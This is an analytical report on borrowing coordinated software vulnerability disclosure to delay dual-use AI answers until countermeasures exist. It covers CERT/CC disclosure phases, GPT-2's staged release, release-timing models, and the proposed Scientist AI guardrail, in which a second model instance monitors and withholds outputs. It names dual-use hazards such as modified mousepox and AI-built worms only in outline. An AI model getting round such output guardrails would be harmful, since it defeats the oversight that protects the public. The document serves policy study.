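# Coordinated vulnerability disclosure as a model for delaying dual-use AI answers

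## How software flaws are disclosed, and what delaying an AI answer would mean

Coordinated vulnerability disclosure (CVD) is the practice of reporting a software flaw privately to those who can fix it and publishing it later. Security researchers and software companies have worked this way for about thirty years, and in several jurisdictions they are now legally expected to. AI systems that answer scientific and technical questions raise a related problem, because some answers are dual-use, meaning they would help both legitimate users and people who intend harm. CVD suggests an option between answering and refusing, in which the system's operator withholds the answer until a vaccine, a detection method or some other protection is in place, and then releases it. No public scheme appears to do this across the sciences, so the evidence for and against it comes from software, biosecurity and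 restricted releases of AI models.

### Flaws, exploits and patches

CERT/CC is a centre at Carnegie Mellon University that passes reports of software flaws between the people who find them and the people who can fix them. It defines a vulnerability as a set of conditions or behaviours that lets someone violate a security policy, even an unwritten one. A vulnerability can come from a programming mistake, a design decision, a configuration, or an unexpected interaction between two systems that each work as intended. An exploit is software that uses a vulnerability to achieve some effect, which may be an attack or just a demonstration that the flaw is real. A patch is a change to the software that removes the flaw.

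A patch fixes a product, but attackers target instances of it, meaning the copies running on particular machines. A company can finish a patch on Monday and still have thousands of customers running the old version the following year. CERT/CC therefore separates CVD, which deals with the product, from vulnerability management, which finds the unpatched copies. The same distinction applies to countermeasures in general, meaning anything that lowers the harm a known hazard can do. A vaccine in a freezer exists, for example, but it is deployed only once it is in use where the harm would occur.

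"Zero-day" is the most ambiguous of the common terms. CERT/CC's *Improving Definitions of Common Terms* describes the life of a flaw using six events: the vendor learns of it (V), a fix becomes ready (F), owners deploy the fix (D), the public learns of the flaw (P), an exploit becomes public (X), and attacks begin (A). People use "zero-day vulnerability" to mean at least three things: a flaw that neither the vendor nor the public knows about yet, one the public learned of before the vendor did (P ≺ V, where ≺ means "before"), or one the public learned of before a fix was ready (P ≺ F). "Zero-day exploit" and "zero-day attack" also have three meanings each, so two people can call a case a zero-day for different reasons without noticing. In all of these meanings, defenders have had no time, or not enough, to prepare.

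### One flaw, from private report to publication

Suppose a researcher testing a file-transfer program that many hospitals use finds that a badly formed request makes the program release files without a password. CERT/CC's *Phases of Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure* divides what should happen next into six phases.

After the discovery phase, the researcher who found the flaw is called the finder. In the reporting phase, the finder writes up the flaw and sends the report to the vendor, the company that can fix the program. If the vendor does not reply, or if a dozen other companies have built the same code into their own products, the finder can go to a coordinator such as CERT/CC, which passes the report on and coordinates the response. In the validation and prioritisation phase, an analyst at the vendor checks that the report is accurate and ranks it against the others in the queue.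 During remediation, the vendor writes and tests a patch, and the finder confirms that it works.

All this time the flaw is under embargo, so only the finder and the people the finder has told know about it. If the finder announces the length of the embargo in advance, for example 90 days, that period is called the disclosure window. The embargo ends with the public awareness phase, in which the finder, vendor and coordinator publish advisories describing the flaw and its remedy. In the last phase, deployment, the hospitals install the patch.

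Publication comes before deployment, and that order matters for the comparison with AI. The hospital's administrator reads about the flaw in the same advisory as the attacker, and must then install the patch before the attacker exploits the flaw. Finders and coordinators can warn some owners privately, but when a product has many unknown users, it takes a public notice to get the patch installed. Textbook CVD therefore ends secrecy once a countermeasure exists. The proposal for AI answers, on its more cautious reading, would maintain secrecy until the countermeasure is deployed, which is a stricter requirement than in software practice.

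When a vendor has gone out of business, nobody will patch its software, and a flaw in it becomes what CERT/CC calls a forever day. Coordinators may still publish the flaw, reasoning that owners who know about it can at least isolate or retire the machine. Hazards in chemistry and biology have no vendor either, but the reasoning is much weaker there because people cannot replace their immune systems.

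CERT/CC's *The CERT Guide to CVD in a Nutshell* reduces coordinated vulnerability disclosure to two questions that participants keep asking: what should they do about what they now know, and who else needs to know what, and when? They stop when there is nothing more to do and nobody else needs to know.

### The quarrel behind the practice

CERT/CC has coordinated disclosures since it began work in 1988, according to its own *The CERT Guide to Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure*, and the trade publication CyberScoop credits it with pioneering the model. Some people who found flaws preferred full disclosure, which meant publishing everything at once, including demonstration code, with at most a day's warning to the vendor. According to CERT/CC's *What is Vulnerability Coordination?*, they argued that customers would learn about faults in what they had bought, could demand action from the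 vendor, and could choose better next time. They presumably also feared that if only the vendor was told about a flaw, it could leave it unfixed for years, while customers who might have switched the product off kept using it and an attacker might already have found the flaw. Vendors feared that publication would give every attacker instructions for exploiting a flaw before customers had a remedy.

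As CERT/CC describes it, a compromise called "responsible disclosure" had the finder tell the vendor that publication would follow on a set schedule, and the vendor had to work to that schedule. Vendors and finders judged what was "responsible" by their own values. Vendors thought it irresponsible to publish before there was a patch, while finders objected to how long vendors took to produce one. CERT/CC and many other organisations now prefer the word "coordinated", which Microsoft was already using in 2010.

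The compromise has since been written into rules. *Coordinated Flaw Disclosure for AI* (Cattell, Ghosh and Kaffee, 2024) lists some of them: United States federal civilian agencies must have disclosure policies, the European Union's NIS 2 Directive requires operators of critical infrastructure to set up CVD processes, and its Cyber Resilience Act places a similar duty on software manufacturers. Despite these rules, according to CERT/CC, people in the field still disagree strongly about when to release information, how much detail to include, and who should receive it. Anyone who wants to limit the damage a piece of knowledge can do can adjust the same three things, and schemes that look alike often adjust different ones.

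### A third choice between answering and refusing

The idea of applying this practice to AI predates current systems. In *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence*, a report by 26 researchers, Brundage, Avin and colleagues (2018) asked whether it might be right to "abstain from or merely delay" publishing some AI findings for security reasons. They cited the precedent of computer security, where researchers keep exploits against important systems private until the developers have had a chance to fix the flaw. They left the question open for further research and stressed that openness has large and well-recognised benefits, which any restriction should respect.

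In 2018 the finding was a piece of AI research, and a human researcher would decide whether to publish it. Now an AI system may produce the finding itself. *Agentic Economies for Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (2026) raises the concern that AI scientists, systems that carry out research largely by themselves, could produce new knowledge so fast that dangerous information spreads irreversibly. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) includes "proportionate controls on releasing exceptionally dangerous procedural information" in a long list of safeguards, but that phrase leaves open what a proportionate control would be.

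*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) sets out a research plan for Scientist AI, a system designed to explain the world and to have no goals of its own. Its world model generates theories that would account for the observed data, and its inference machine uses those theories to estimate the probability that a given answer to a question is true. Because it outputs probabilities, the same machinery can serve as a guardrail that checks an AI system's output before it takes effect. The guardrail collects the plausible interpretations of a safety rule, estimates the probability that the output would violate at least one of them, and rejects the output if that probability exceeds a preset threshold. Since a user could exploit Scientist AI itself to design weapons, Bengio and colleagues propose that a second instance assess each question or answer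 and withhold the answer if the estimated probability of harm is too high. They add that the guardrail must be at least as capable as the system it guards, that it can pass difficult cases to humans, and that technical measures will not suffice without law and international agreement.

The threshold rule has no date in it. Call the system's estimated probability that giving an answer will lead to a specified harm the harm estimate, h, and the threshold τ. The rule is to answer if h ≤ τ and to withhold otherwise. But h depends on the state of the world into which the answer goes, and countermeasures change that state. Write h₀ for the harm estimate if the answer goes out with no countermeasure deployed, and h₁ for the estimate with the countermeasure deployed, assuming that h₁ is no larger than h₀. Three cases follow:

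- If h₀ ≤ τ, the system answers now.
- If h₁ ≤ τ < h₀, the system holds the answer until the countermeasure is deployed.
- If h₁ > τ, the system refuses, and goes on refusing unless a better countermeasure turns up.

The middle case is delayed release. Suppose the threshold is 1 in 10,000, and an answer has a harm estimate of 1 in 500 today but 1 in 50,000 once a detection method is in use. The same answer would fail the test this year and pass it later. A rule based only on today's estimate would treat it exactly like an answer that will always be dangerous. The design seems to allow asking for both estimates, though it is unclear how accurate they would be. Bengio and colleagues already plan to ask the system hypothetical questions, including ones that assume someone has taken a particular mitigating action, although their purpose is to keep the system's predictions from influencing the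 events they predict.

*Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (Navaie, 2026) proposes a code of conduct for human researchers with a four-level disclosure ladder, meant to reconcile transparency with commercial confidentiality and the hazards of some information. The code governs the research record, not answers to users' questions. An AI system that delays an answer also risks helping an attacker, because announcing "there is an answer, and it is too dangerous to give you yet" tells them that the search is worth continuing.

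### What delayed release is not

Delay is most similar to permanent refusal, and the two look identical to the user on the day of asking. But someone who delays an answer, unlike someone who refuses for good, takes on a duty to find out whether the date or condition for releasing it has arrived. If the condition is that a countermeasure exists, they also have an interest in seeing that somebody builds it.

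Removing details changes the content of a release but not its date. *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms* (2026), for example, describes a proof of concept for a new class of malicious software. The research team published the evidence for the threat, withheld or blurred some operational details, and informed several Canadian government bodies before the public release. CERT/CC describes the same practice in software, where a finder publishes the flaw but withholds the demonstration code. This works well when readers and attackers need different information, as they do when the aim is to warn, but badly when both want the same procedure, as with many of the hard dual-use answers. Removing details is also easy to combine with delay, by publishing a summary immediately and the details once a countermeasure is in place.

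Staged release of a whole model is the third thing to keep separate. *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (Shevlane and Dafoe, 2020) describes how OpenAI did this with GPT-2. In February 2019 OpenAI announced that it would not immediately share the trained weights of its larger GPT-2 models. Weights are the numbers a model has learned, and whoever has them can run the model. GPT-2 wrote passable prose, and OpenAI worried that people would use it to mass-produce fake product reviews, comments and news. It adopted a policy of staged release and called this "an experiment in responsible disclosure", borrowing the phrase from computer security.

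OpenAI's critics also drew their arguments from software security. Two master's students at Brown University rebuilt a version of GPT-2 and published it to show that a malicious actor could do the same, which they said made partial publication futile. One of them, Aaron Gokaslan, pointed out that delays in software often last only about a month, while OpenAI's lasted several. A team at the University of Washington built Grover, a model designed to write disinformation, and published the code, arguing that defenders need to study the attack. Richard Socher, chief scientist at Salesforce, first objected that models like GPT-2 were not dangerous. Later, when his own team published one, he accepted that they were and argued that the danger was a reason for more openness. Shevlane and Dafoe doubt that lessons from software apply so directly to AI research, for reasons related to what can serve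 as a patch.

OpenAI held back a whole model, which delayed every harmless use of the larger versions along with the harmful ones. Once the weights were public, nobody could withhold anything the model was able to write. Delaying an answer holds back only a single output, while everyone else can keep using the model. This works only where the operator keeps control of the model, because someone who runs published weights on their own machine can ignore the embargo.

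A fourth scheme uses the vocabulary of CVD for a different purpose, which is reporting flaws in AI systems. Cattell and colleagues want to adapt CVD to cover flaws such as bias against a group that nobody tested for. For *FLARE-AI* (2026), Longpre, Zhu and colleagues compared twelve existing channels for such reports, consulted 49 experts, and built a form that can send one report to several developers at once. In these proposals the AI system is the faulty product, whereas in delayed release it takes the role of the finder, and the flaw is in a piece of equipment, a supply chain or the human body.

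### The argument in five premises

The argument for borrowing from software disclosure starts with a hypothetical AI system that has produced a dual-use answer. The "holder" is whoever or whatever controls that answer, which could be the developer, an operator, or perhaps the system's own guardrail.

1. A countermeasure is possible. Someone could build and deploy a thing that substantially lowers the harm the answer can do.
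2. The holder can tell defenders without telling attackers, a defender being anyone able to build or deploy that protection.
3. The secret lasts long enough. Nobody who intends harm steals the answer or reaches it independently (the latter is rediscovery) before the countermeasure is deployed.
4. The delay ends. The date arrives or the condition comes true, and the holder then releases the answer.
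5. People have good reason to trust the holder to apply the rule, both in choosing what to withhold and in letting it go.

The conclusion is that AI systems should have delayed release as a third option, because for answers that meet all these conditions, it does less harm than answering immediately and gives up less benefit than refusing permanently.

Delaying an answer is better than giving it immediately when a countermeasure is possible, the people who could build it can be told privately, and the secret lasts long enough. Without a possible countermeasure, waiting only postpones the same harm. Without a private channel, nobody starts on the countermeasure, because the people who could build it don't know that they should. If the secret leaks early, the outcome can be worse than publication, since attackers then have the answer while most defenders do not. Whether delay is better than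 refusal depends almost entirely on whether the delay ends. If it never does, it is a refusal, and the promise of a later answer does not help the chemist or physician who needed one.

The argument also needs all five conditions to hold at once. If they were independent and each had a probability of 0.9, the probability of all five holding would be 0.59. They are not independent, and some of the dependencies make it harder to meet all five. A countermeasure that takes ten years to build requires keeping the secret for ten years, and each additional defender who is told the secret might leak it.

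The premises of coordinated disclosure look easy to meet in software because the vendor is usually known, can usually write a patch, and has an address where the finder can send a report. For a scientific hazard, the right defender may be a laboratory that the holder of the information has never heard of. This gives some force to the argument, which *Agentic Economies for Autonomous Scientific Discovery* attributes to advocates of open access, that wide access to capable AI may speed up the discovery of countermeasures and that restricting it concentrates power.

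The worry about power bears on the premise about trust, and Brundage and colleagues raised it in 2018. They warned against using concern about misuse as an excuse for secrecy that is really meant to protect corporate competitiveness. They wanted anyone who adopts a practice such as responsible disclosure to state the reasons publicly so that others can evaluate them. If the finder of a software flaw abuses an embargo, the vendor knows what the flaw is and can object. But the company that operates an AI system may be the only party that knows what answer it is withholding, and it may also sell access to the system that produced the answer.

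## How the date of release changes harm and benefit

Withholding a dual-use answer deprives legitimate users of its benefits every day. The protection from delay shrinks each month, because it becomes more likely that someone hostile has worked out the same thing. A delay that does good in its first few months can therefore do more harm than good by its fifth year. The model below, which is this report's own illustration and not a published result, shows when that happens. It omits a great deal so that readers can trace each conclusion to an assumption.

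### Four quantities and a stopping date

Suppose an AI system has produced a hazardous answer. Its holder has already told the people who could build a countermeasure and must now decide when to tell everyone else. Four quantities matter:

- h is the expected harm per year while attackers have the finding and no countermeasure is in use. (It is a yearly amount here, not the probability that h stood for in the guardrail's threshold rule.)
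- b is the yearly benefit of public release.
- λ is the yearly rate of hostile rediscovery. A rate of 3 means that attackers need four months on average.
- C is the number of years until the countermeasure is deployed, and it is the same whether or not the holder publishes.

Harm and benefit have to be in the same unit, which is difficult when one is measured in lives and the other in research time. Shevlane and Dafoe avoid this difficulty by leaving b out and weighing only the security effects of publishing. They warn that a publication that harms security may still be worth making for economic growth, scientific progress or civilian control of science. A security assessment alone therefore cannot set a release date.

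The model assumes that the harm stops once the countermeasure is in use and that the holder then publishes, so only the years before C differ between one policy and another. If the holder publishes today, attackers have the finding for all C years. The harm is hC and the benefit is bC. If the holder waits, attackers have the finding only from the moment they rediscover it. At a constant rate λ, the chance that they still lack it after t years is e^(−λt), and adding up that chance over the whole embargo gives (1 − e^(−λC))/λ years in which they are expected to be without it. Waiting saves h for each of those years and gives up b for all C years. Dividing both amounts by C, holding until the countermeasure beats releasing now when

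h(1 − e^(−λC))/(λC) > b

The fraction multiplying h is the expected share of the embargo in which attackers still lack the finding. When rediscovery is slow, this share is close to 1 and the test reduces to whether the yearly harm exceeds the yearly benefit. When λC is large, the share is roughly 1/(λC), so a long embargo on something easy to rediscover protects people for only a small part of its length.

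This test compares only two dates, today and C, and a better one may lie between them. At time t, holding on a little longer saves harm at the rate h·e^(−λt) and costs benefit at the rate b. The saving falls as time passes while the cost stays the same. The holder should stop when they are equal, which happens at

ln(h/b)/λ years

unless the countermeasure arrives sooner. In other words, the holder should keep quiet until the chance that attackers still lack the finding has fallen to b/h. If h is no larger than b, there is no reason to wait at all.

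The release date depends on the logarithm of the harm, so misestimating the harm matters less than one might expect. Doubling h moves the date by 0.69/λ years, while doubling λ halves the delay. A holder with limited research time would often do better to estimate how quickly others could find the same thing than to refine an estimate of the harm.

### A worked example

For a finding whose yearly harm is twenty times its yearly benefit (h = 20b), with λ = 3 and a countermeasure five years away, the stopping date is ln(20)/3, or almost exactly one year. At that point there is a 5% chance that attackers still lack the finding.

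| Release date | Expected harm over five years | Benefit over five years | Net gain over releasing today |
|---|---|---|---|
| Today | 100b | 5b | 0 |
| After 90 days | 96.5b | 4.8b | 3.2b |
| After 1 year | 93.7b | 4b | 5.3b |
| After 5 years | 93.3b | 0 | 1.7b |

The last four years of a five-year embargo prevent about 0.3b of harm but forgo 4b of benefit. A holder who compared only the full embargo with immediate release would still choose the embargo and think it justified, because it is the better of those two options. If the countermeasure were seven years away instead of five, immediate release would be better than an embargo lasting until then.

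The table also shows that the release date makes little difference in this example. Even the best date leaves about 94% of the harm, because attackers are expected to have the finding after four months whatever the holder does. Deploying the countermeasure a year earlier would prevent about 20b of harm, nearly four times as much as the best release date prevents. An embargo on a finding like this one is therefore useful mainly if someone uses the time to develop a countermeasure.

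If rediscovery is slower, with λ = 0.1 (about once in ten years) and everything else unchanged, the stopping date is thirty years away, long after the countermeasure arrives. Holding for the full five years then gains about 74b.

### One attacker or all of them

When a single attacker rediscovers the finding, harm often rises to only a share ρ of the rate that publication would cause. The model so far has set ρ to 1. If ρ is lower, withholding the finding still prevents at least h(1 − ρ) of harm a year, however much time has passed. If h(1 − ρ) exceeds b, there is no deadline and the holder should wait for the countermeasure.

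In the worked example this happens whenever ρ is below 0.95. If one attacker does half the harm of publication, holding for five years gains about 48b, compared with 12b for releasing after one year, and the ranking in the table reverses. The result favoring a one-year deadline is therefore fragile, and it becomes more fragile as the hazard gets worse, because it holds only if ρ is greater than 1 − b/h. For a finding whose yearly harm is ten thousand times its yearly benefit, one attacker would have to do more than 99.99% of the harm of publication for the result to hold.

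Evidence from software suggests that ρ can be small. *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* (Mosk, 2026) cites earlier work by Bilge and Dumitras reporting that attacks using a flaw can increase by several orders of magnitude after it becomes public. If harm rose in proportion to the number of attacks, ρ would be 0.01 or less. Harm probably does not rise that way, because someone holding a secret flaw has good reason to save it for valuable targets, and a few such attacks can do more harm than thousands of indiscriminate ones.

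Who would use the published finding matters more than how many people would read it. Shevlane and Dafoe argue that publication most helps people in a "Goldilocks zone" of capability, who can apply the knowledge but could not have discovered it themselves. If that group is large, one rediscovery does much less harm than publication, so ρ is low. If only laboratories that could have discovered the finding themselves can use it, publication adds few attackers and ρ is high. ρ is also high for anything that spreads by itself, because one release might do most of the harm that a hundred would.

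A fixed ρ still overstates the benefit of secrecy, because more attackers will rediscover the finding after the first one does. Shevlane and Dafoe point out that attackers may also share what they know. As the finding spreads, secrecy prevents less harm, and a deadline can again be justified, at a later date.

### Early access and slower countermeasures

Giving some legitimate users the finding early reduces the benefit lost by waiting. If half the benefit reaches users during the embargo, the loss falls from b to b/2 a year, and the stopping date in the worked example moves from twelve months to just under fifteen. But if leaks from those users raise the rate at which attackers obtain the finding from 3 to 4 a year, the stopping date falls to about eleven months and the net gain drops from 5.3b to 4.4b, which is less than if no extra users had been told.

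Early access is worthwhile in this example because of its effect on C. Once attackers have the finding, harm runs at 20b a year, so bringing the countermeasure forward by 17 days makes up for the extra leaks. The case for telling more people therefore depends mostly on choosing people who can speed up protection, and only slightly on how much they benefit from the finding.

Secrecy can also push C the other way. Shevlane and Dafoe list, among the things that decide whether publication helps defence, how many additional people and organisations would start working on a solution. An embargo keeps those people away from the problem. The most that secrecy can gain in return is the attackers' expected delay, which is never more than 1/λ years. With λ = 3 that is four months, so if the embargo slows the countermeasure by more than four months, immediate publication is better however dangerous the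 finding is. Smaller delays are enough to spoil particular plans in the worked example: about one month cancels the gain from holding for five years, and about three months cancels the gain from releasing after one. (These figures go back to ρ = 1. When one rediscovery does much less harm than publication, secrecy can afford to slow the countermeasure by longer.)

Some announcements attract no new defenders. Shevlane and Dafoe note that when a technology has one obvious misuse, warning about it is redundant because the people who could respond already know about it.

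C may also depend on how many other findings are waiting. *When Discovery Outpaces Remediation* (2026) treats fixing software flaws as a queue. Advanced AI could speed up the discovery of flaws, and the backlog grows if reports arrive faster than an organisation can handle them. Suppose a team can handle ten reports a month and receives twelve. After a year it has 24 reports waiting, and a new one waits more than two months before anyone starts on it. Neither publication nor secrecy would shorten that wait much. An AI system that reported every hazardous finding to the same few defenders could create a similar backlog, and each embargo would last longer than the one before.

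### Release cannot be undone

The formulas assume that h, b and λ are known, but the holder of a new finding knows none of them well. Publication cannot be undone, so a holder who expects better information benefits from keeping the option to publish later. The stopping formula does not include this benefit.

Suppose there is a 90% chance that a finding is harmless (h is zero) and a 10% chance that h is 6b a year. The average harm is 0.6b a year, which is less than b, so under the formula, publishing immediately is best. If attackers would not find it by themselves, publishing yields 2b on average over five years, because the 5b of benefit is reduced by a 10% chance of 30b of harm. Now suppose that one month of expert review would settle whether the finding is harmless. Reviewing first, and publishing only if it is, yields about 4.4b on average, because the review avoids the chance of harm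 and delays the benefit by only a month.

This argument supports short delays only while someone is investigating, and it weakens when rediscovery is fast. At λ = 3, there is about a one in five chance that attackers will have the finding within the month. If a single attacker can do all the harm, that rediscovery removes the choice that waiting was meant to preserve. Holding is also not completely reversible, because a patient who needs the answer may die during the embargo.

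Commey (2026), in *Who Does Withholding Delay?*, treats irreversibility differently when calculating when a laboratory should release a dual-use AI model. Releasing the weights carries a one-time loss because nobody can recall the copies. This loss makes release less attractive even if no one is learning anything by waiting, so it accounts for the permanence of release but not the value of waiting for information. Commey also allows for one-time losses from withholding, such as a break-in at the provider or political capture of whoever controls access, although the baseline calculation sets them to zero. These losses are real possibilities for a withheld answer, because a store of dangerous findings is a target for theft.

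### When someone can hurry the countermeasure

Economists of software security have modelled the date of disclosure since at least the 2000s, and in one influential model C is not fixed. In *Optimal Policy for Software Vulnerability Disclosure* (Arora, Telang and Xu, 2008), a social planner, which could be a body such as CERT/CC, sets the disclosure window, called the protected period. The vendor then decides when to release a patch, and the length of the period influences both how fast the patch comes and how good it is. *The Oracle's Gambit* (Landolt, Lorenz and colleagues, 2026) summarises the best policy as a deadline between immediate disclosure and lasting secrecy, which gives the vendor time to patch and also makes it patch sooner.

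In a simplified case, a vendor left alone would finish a patch in twelve months, because its customers bear most of the losses from attacks. If the flaw were public, attacks would increase, customers would complain or leave, and the vendor would pay to finish the patch in six months. If the planner sets a nine-month deadline for publishing the flaw, the vendor has no reason to finish sooner, but each day of delay after the deadline is expensive, so the patch arrives in month nine. A six-month deadline brings the patch in month six. A three-month deadline doesn't bring it any earlier, because six months is the fastest the vendor is willing to pay for, and customers are exposed to a public, unpatched flaw for three months. If the planner cares only about customers' losses, six months is the best deadline, and the planner never has to carry out the threat to publish before a patch exists.

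Threatening to publish by an earlier deadline can bring the patch forward only if the vendor is able to work faster and would be harmed by publication. The stopping date ln(h/b)/λ depends instead on secrets decaying and on users losing benefits while they wait, so it can apply to a scientific hazard that has no vendor. Publishing such a hazard may still alarm governments and attract research funding, which is the attention effect Shevlane and Dafoe describe. That effect requires publication, whereas Arora and colleagues' deadline works best when the vendor meets it.

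*Network Security* (Choi, Fershtman and Gandal, 2010) models a vendor that chooses both how much to invest in security and whether to disclose flaws, according to Landolt and colleagues. Fershtman, Gandal and Choi explain in an earlier discussion paper, also titled *Network Security*, that disclosing a flaw with an update protects only the customers who install the update, but helps attackers work out what the flaw was. As a simplified example, suppose a share u of customers install the update, and there is a probability p that attackers would have found the flaw anyway. Staying silent exposes everyone with probability p, while disclosing exposes the remaining share, 1 − u, for certain. Disclosure reduces expected harm when p is greater than 1 − u, so if 60% install, attackers must have had more than a 40% chance of finding the flaw by themselves.

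Whether a firm would choose to disclose depends on having a vendor with customers and profits to consider, but the arithmetic of partial protection applies to vaccines as well as updates. Harm can continue after C because some people may still lack the protection. If h = 20b and 90% of the people at risk have the protection, harm among the rest could still run at 2b a year if attackers had the finding, which is more than the benefit of publishing. If attackers had not already rediscovered the finding, the holder would have reason to keep it secret even after deployment, until more than 95% of people had the protection.

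Canann's *Toward a Theory of Vulnerability Disclosure Policy* adds an attacker who decides whether searching for flaws is worth the effort, and users who decide whether installing an update is worth the trouble. Disclosure can be the best policy only when it is easy for the attacker to search for an unknown flaw. If searching is hard, the attacker might never attack without disclosure, which would reveal the flaw and remove the need to search. If searching is easy, attacks happen anyway, and disclosure at least lets users protect themselves. The timing model gives a similar result, since an easier search means a larger λ and a shorter delay. Canann's result also depends on vendors issuing updates and users installing them, but not on publicity making a vendor work faster.

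### When attackers and defenders use the same AI

Landolt and colleagues argue that AI is undermining three conditions on which the protected period relied: attackers do not already know the flaw, patching is faster than independent rediscovery, and working out an attack from a published patch takes longer than updating most machines. If all three become harder to meet, they reason, the important decision passes from the person who finds a flaw to the laboratory that releases an AI model able to find flaws.

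They treat that decision as a game in which the laboratory commits to a release date, and then a defender and an adversary race to patch or exploit the same flaws. The defender has to find a flaw, write, test and ship a patch, and wait for users to install it, while the adversary needs only a working exploit. Giving both sides a better model at the same time barely helps the defender. As the shared model advances from GPT-4o to Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic first gave only to selected organisations for defensive work, defender welfare goes from −13.79 to −13.22 and attack frequency rises from 0.27 to 0.34. Giving Mythos Preview to the defender first, while the adversary still has the previous model, raises welfare to −9.47. In their calibration, the best head start for that release is 24 weeks.

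The 24-week figure deserves little confidence. Landolt and colleagues estimated each model's capabilities by having GPT-5.1 play five experts who converted benchmark results into weekly success rates. They set the penalty for delay at the middle of the range in which the best window is neither zero nor the maximum, which partly built in a window of intermediate length. They also assumed that the adversary cannot obtain the new model, or an equally good one, before the window closes. Their comparison of a head start with simultaneous release is more convincing than the figure, because it follows from the defender's longer list of tasks. Their finding that an "embargo" performs worse is little evidence for or against delayed release, because they use the word to mean withholding the model from defenders as well.

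Commey models how restricting an AI system can give adversaries a lead over defenders. Sophisticated adversaries can steal a model, copy one by training on its outputs, or use a foreign release, while defenders without comparable resources may have to wait longer for a substitute. In Commey's illustrative baseline, adversaries take about 1.05 years on average to get a substitute and defenders about 1.43. Defenders can also be faster. If adversaries obtain substitutes at a rate of 0.2 a year and defenders at 1.5, public release adds about 3.7 times as much expected capability to adversaries as to defenders after one year.

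The same paper replaces the fixed date C with a random one. If defenders deploy protection at a yearly rate μ, the chance that they finish before the adversary gets there and before a public release scheduled s years ahead is

μ/(μ + λ) × (1 − e^(−(μ + λ)s))

In the worked example, where a countermeasure takes five years on average (μ = 0.2) and λ = 3, a one-year window gives defenders a 6% chance of finishing first. A longer window cannot raise that chance above 6.25%. Commey proves that the best window shrinks towards zero as adversaries find substitutes faster, just as ln(h/b)/λ does. The proof covers windows that protect only by letting defenders finish first.

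Opportunistic misuse can overturn the conclusion, for the same reason that a low ρ did. Some people would misuse an AI model if it were easy to get but would never steal one or build their own, and restriction keeps stopping them even after sophisticated adversaries have a substitute. In a simplified version of the model, Commey finds that faster adversaries always strengthen the case for open release over controlled access, but severe opportunistic misuse can keep controlled access the better choice however fast adversaries are. When Commey tried 2,048 combinations of assumptions, open weights with default safeguards came out best in 43.6% of them, a head start for defenders in 31.3%, controlled access in 18.3% and minimally restricted weights in 6.8%. Commey stresses that these percentages are not probabilities. Changing only how widely the assumptions could vary moved the share for controlled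 access from 7.7% to 32.3%.

Both papers are about releasing whole models, but their arguments also apply to the release date of a single answer, because anyone with a comparable model can ask the same question. The rediscovery rate λ is therefore not constant, and may be low while only one company's system can produce the answer, then jump when a competitor publishes equally capable weights. Suppose a holder has planned a one-year delay and such a release comes in the third month. The holder should publish early if one capable attacker could do nearly all the harm, because further delay would then protect little. If most of the danger comes from people who would never think to ask the question, the original delay may still be worth keeping.

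## What counts as a countermeasure

The case for delaying a dual-use answer depends on there being a countermeasure to wait for. Saying that a hazard "has a countermeasure" can mean that someone could develop one, that one exists, or that one is deployed where the harm would occur. The fourth possibility is that no countermeasure can exist.

The holder of an answer faces a different decision under each condition. If no countermeasure can exist, waiting brings no protection, and the holder has to choose between publishing and refusing permanently. If someone could develop one, waiting helps only while someone is developing it. If one exists but few people have it, it still has to be made and delivered, which secrecy can hinder because people rarely seek protection against a threat they have never heard of. Once the countermeasure is deployed, most of the reason for withholding the answer is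 gone.

A new finding can also undo an existing countermeasure. In 2001 Australian researchers trying to control mouse populations reported a modified mousepox virus that killed mice vaccinated against the ordinary one. Mousepox is related to smallpox, and *Information Hazards in Biotechnology* (Lewis, Millett and colleagues, 2018) describes the fear that a similar change would let smallpox overcome its vaccine. Some critics thought the mousepox paper should never have been published, while others credited it with prompting work on smallpox drugs by showing that the vaccine alone might be insufficient. Software has a milder version of the problem. *SoK* (Lbath, Suri and colleagues, 2026) cites a study of 4,080 security fixes in which about 7% failed to remove the flaw completely. A rule for releasing an answer therefore has to require protection that works against the particular finding in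 that answer.

### A good order of events

In *Are We Skillful or Just Lucky?*, Householder and Spring (2022) looked for a way to measure how well coordinated disclosure works. Their model uses the six events by which CERT/CC defines a zero-day, and each has a rough counterpart for a biological hazard.

| Event | Software flaw | Biological hazard |
|---|---|---|
| V | The vendor learns of the flaw | Someone able to develop a vaccine, drug or test learns of the hazard |
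| F | A patch is ready | The vaccine, drug or test works, and factories can make it |
| D | Owners install the patch | Enough of the people at risk have the protection, or laboratories are running the test |
| P | The public learns of the flaw | The public learns that the hazard exists |
| X | Exploit code becomes public | A procedure that others could follow becomes public |
| A | Attacks begin | Someone uses the hazard deliberately, or it emerges in nature |

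Six events can occur in 720 orders, but CERT/CC's *Sequences of Events and Possible Histories in CVD* treats only 70 as possible. A vendor must know about a flaw before fixing it, and a fix must be ready before anyone can install it. CERT/CC also assumes that vendors immediately learn whatever the public learns, and that the public immediately learns of any published exploit.

CERT/CC's *On the Desirability of Possible Histories* ranks the remaining orders by twelve preferences. Nine of them place V, F and D each before public awareness (P), a public exploit (X) and attacks (A), so that defenders are ahead of both the public and attackers. The other three place P before X, P before A, and X before A. The order V, F, D, P, X, A satisfies all twelve, and A, X, P, V, F, D satisfies none.

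Some of these preferences are much harder to satisfy than others. CERT/CC's *Reasoning over Possible Histories* calculates how often each would hold by chance if, at every stage, all possible next events were equally likely. In 11% of cases, a fix would be ready before the public knew about the flaw. In only 3.7%, the lowest figure for any of the twelve preferences, the fix would be deployed before the public knew.

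A fix is usually ready by the time a flaw is disclosed. *Discovery of Timeline and Crowd Reaction of Software Vulnerability Disclosures* (2024) found that, among 312 flaws, the fix came before disclosure in 86% of cases and after it in 6%. *A Fine-Grained Empirical Study of Upstream Security Events and Downstream Mitigation* (2026) covers packages in Maven, a repository of Java code that other programs build on, and found that a fixed release was ready at disclosure for a little over 80% of flaws. For another 106 flaws, the public listing came before the fixed release. In some of those cases the developers had written the fix but not released it, so projects that depended on the package had no fixed version to install.

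Both studies count fixes that were ready, but the cautious version of delayed release requires fixes to be deployed before the information becomes public (D before P). That ordering is the least likely to occur by chance. CERT/CC prefers it too, although a public notice often prompts users to install a patch. Vendors don't need that prompt when they can change a website or send out an automatic update.

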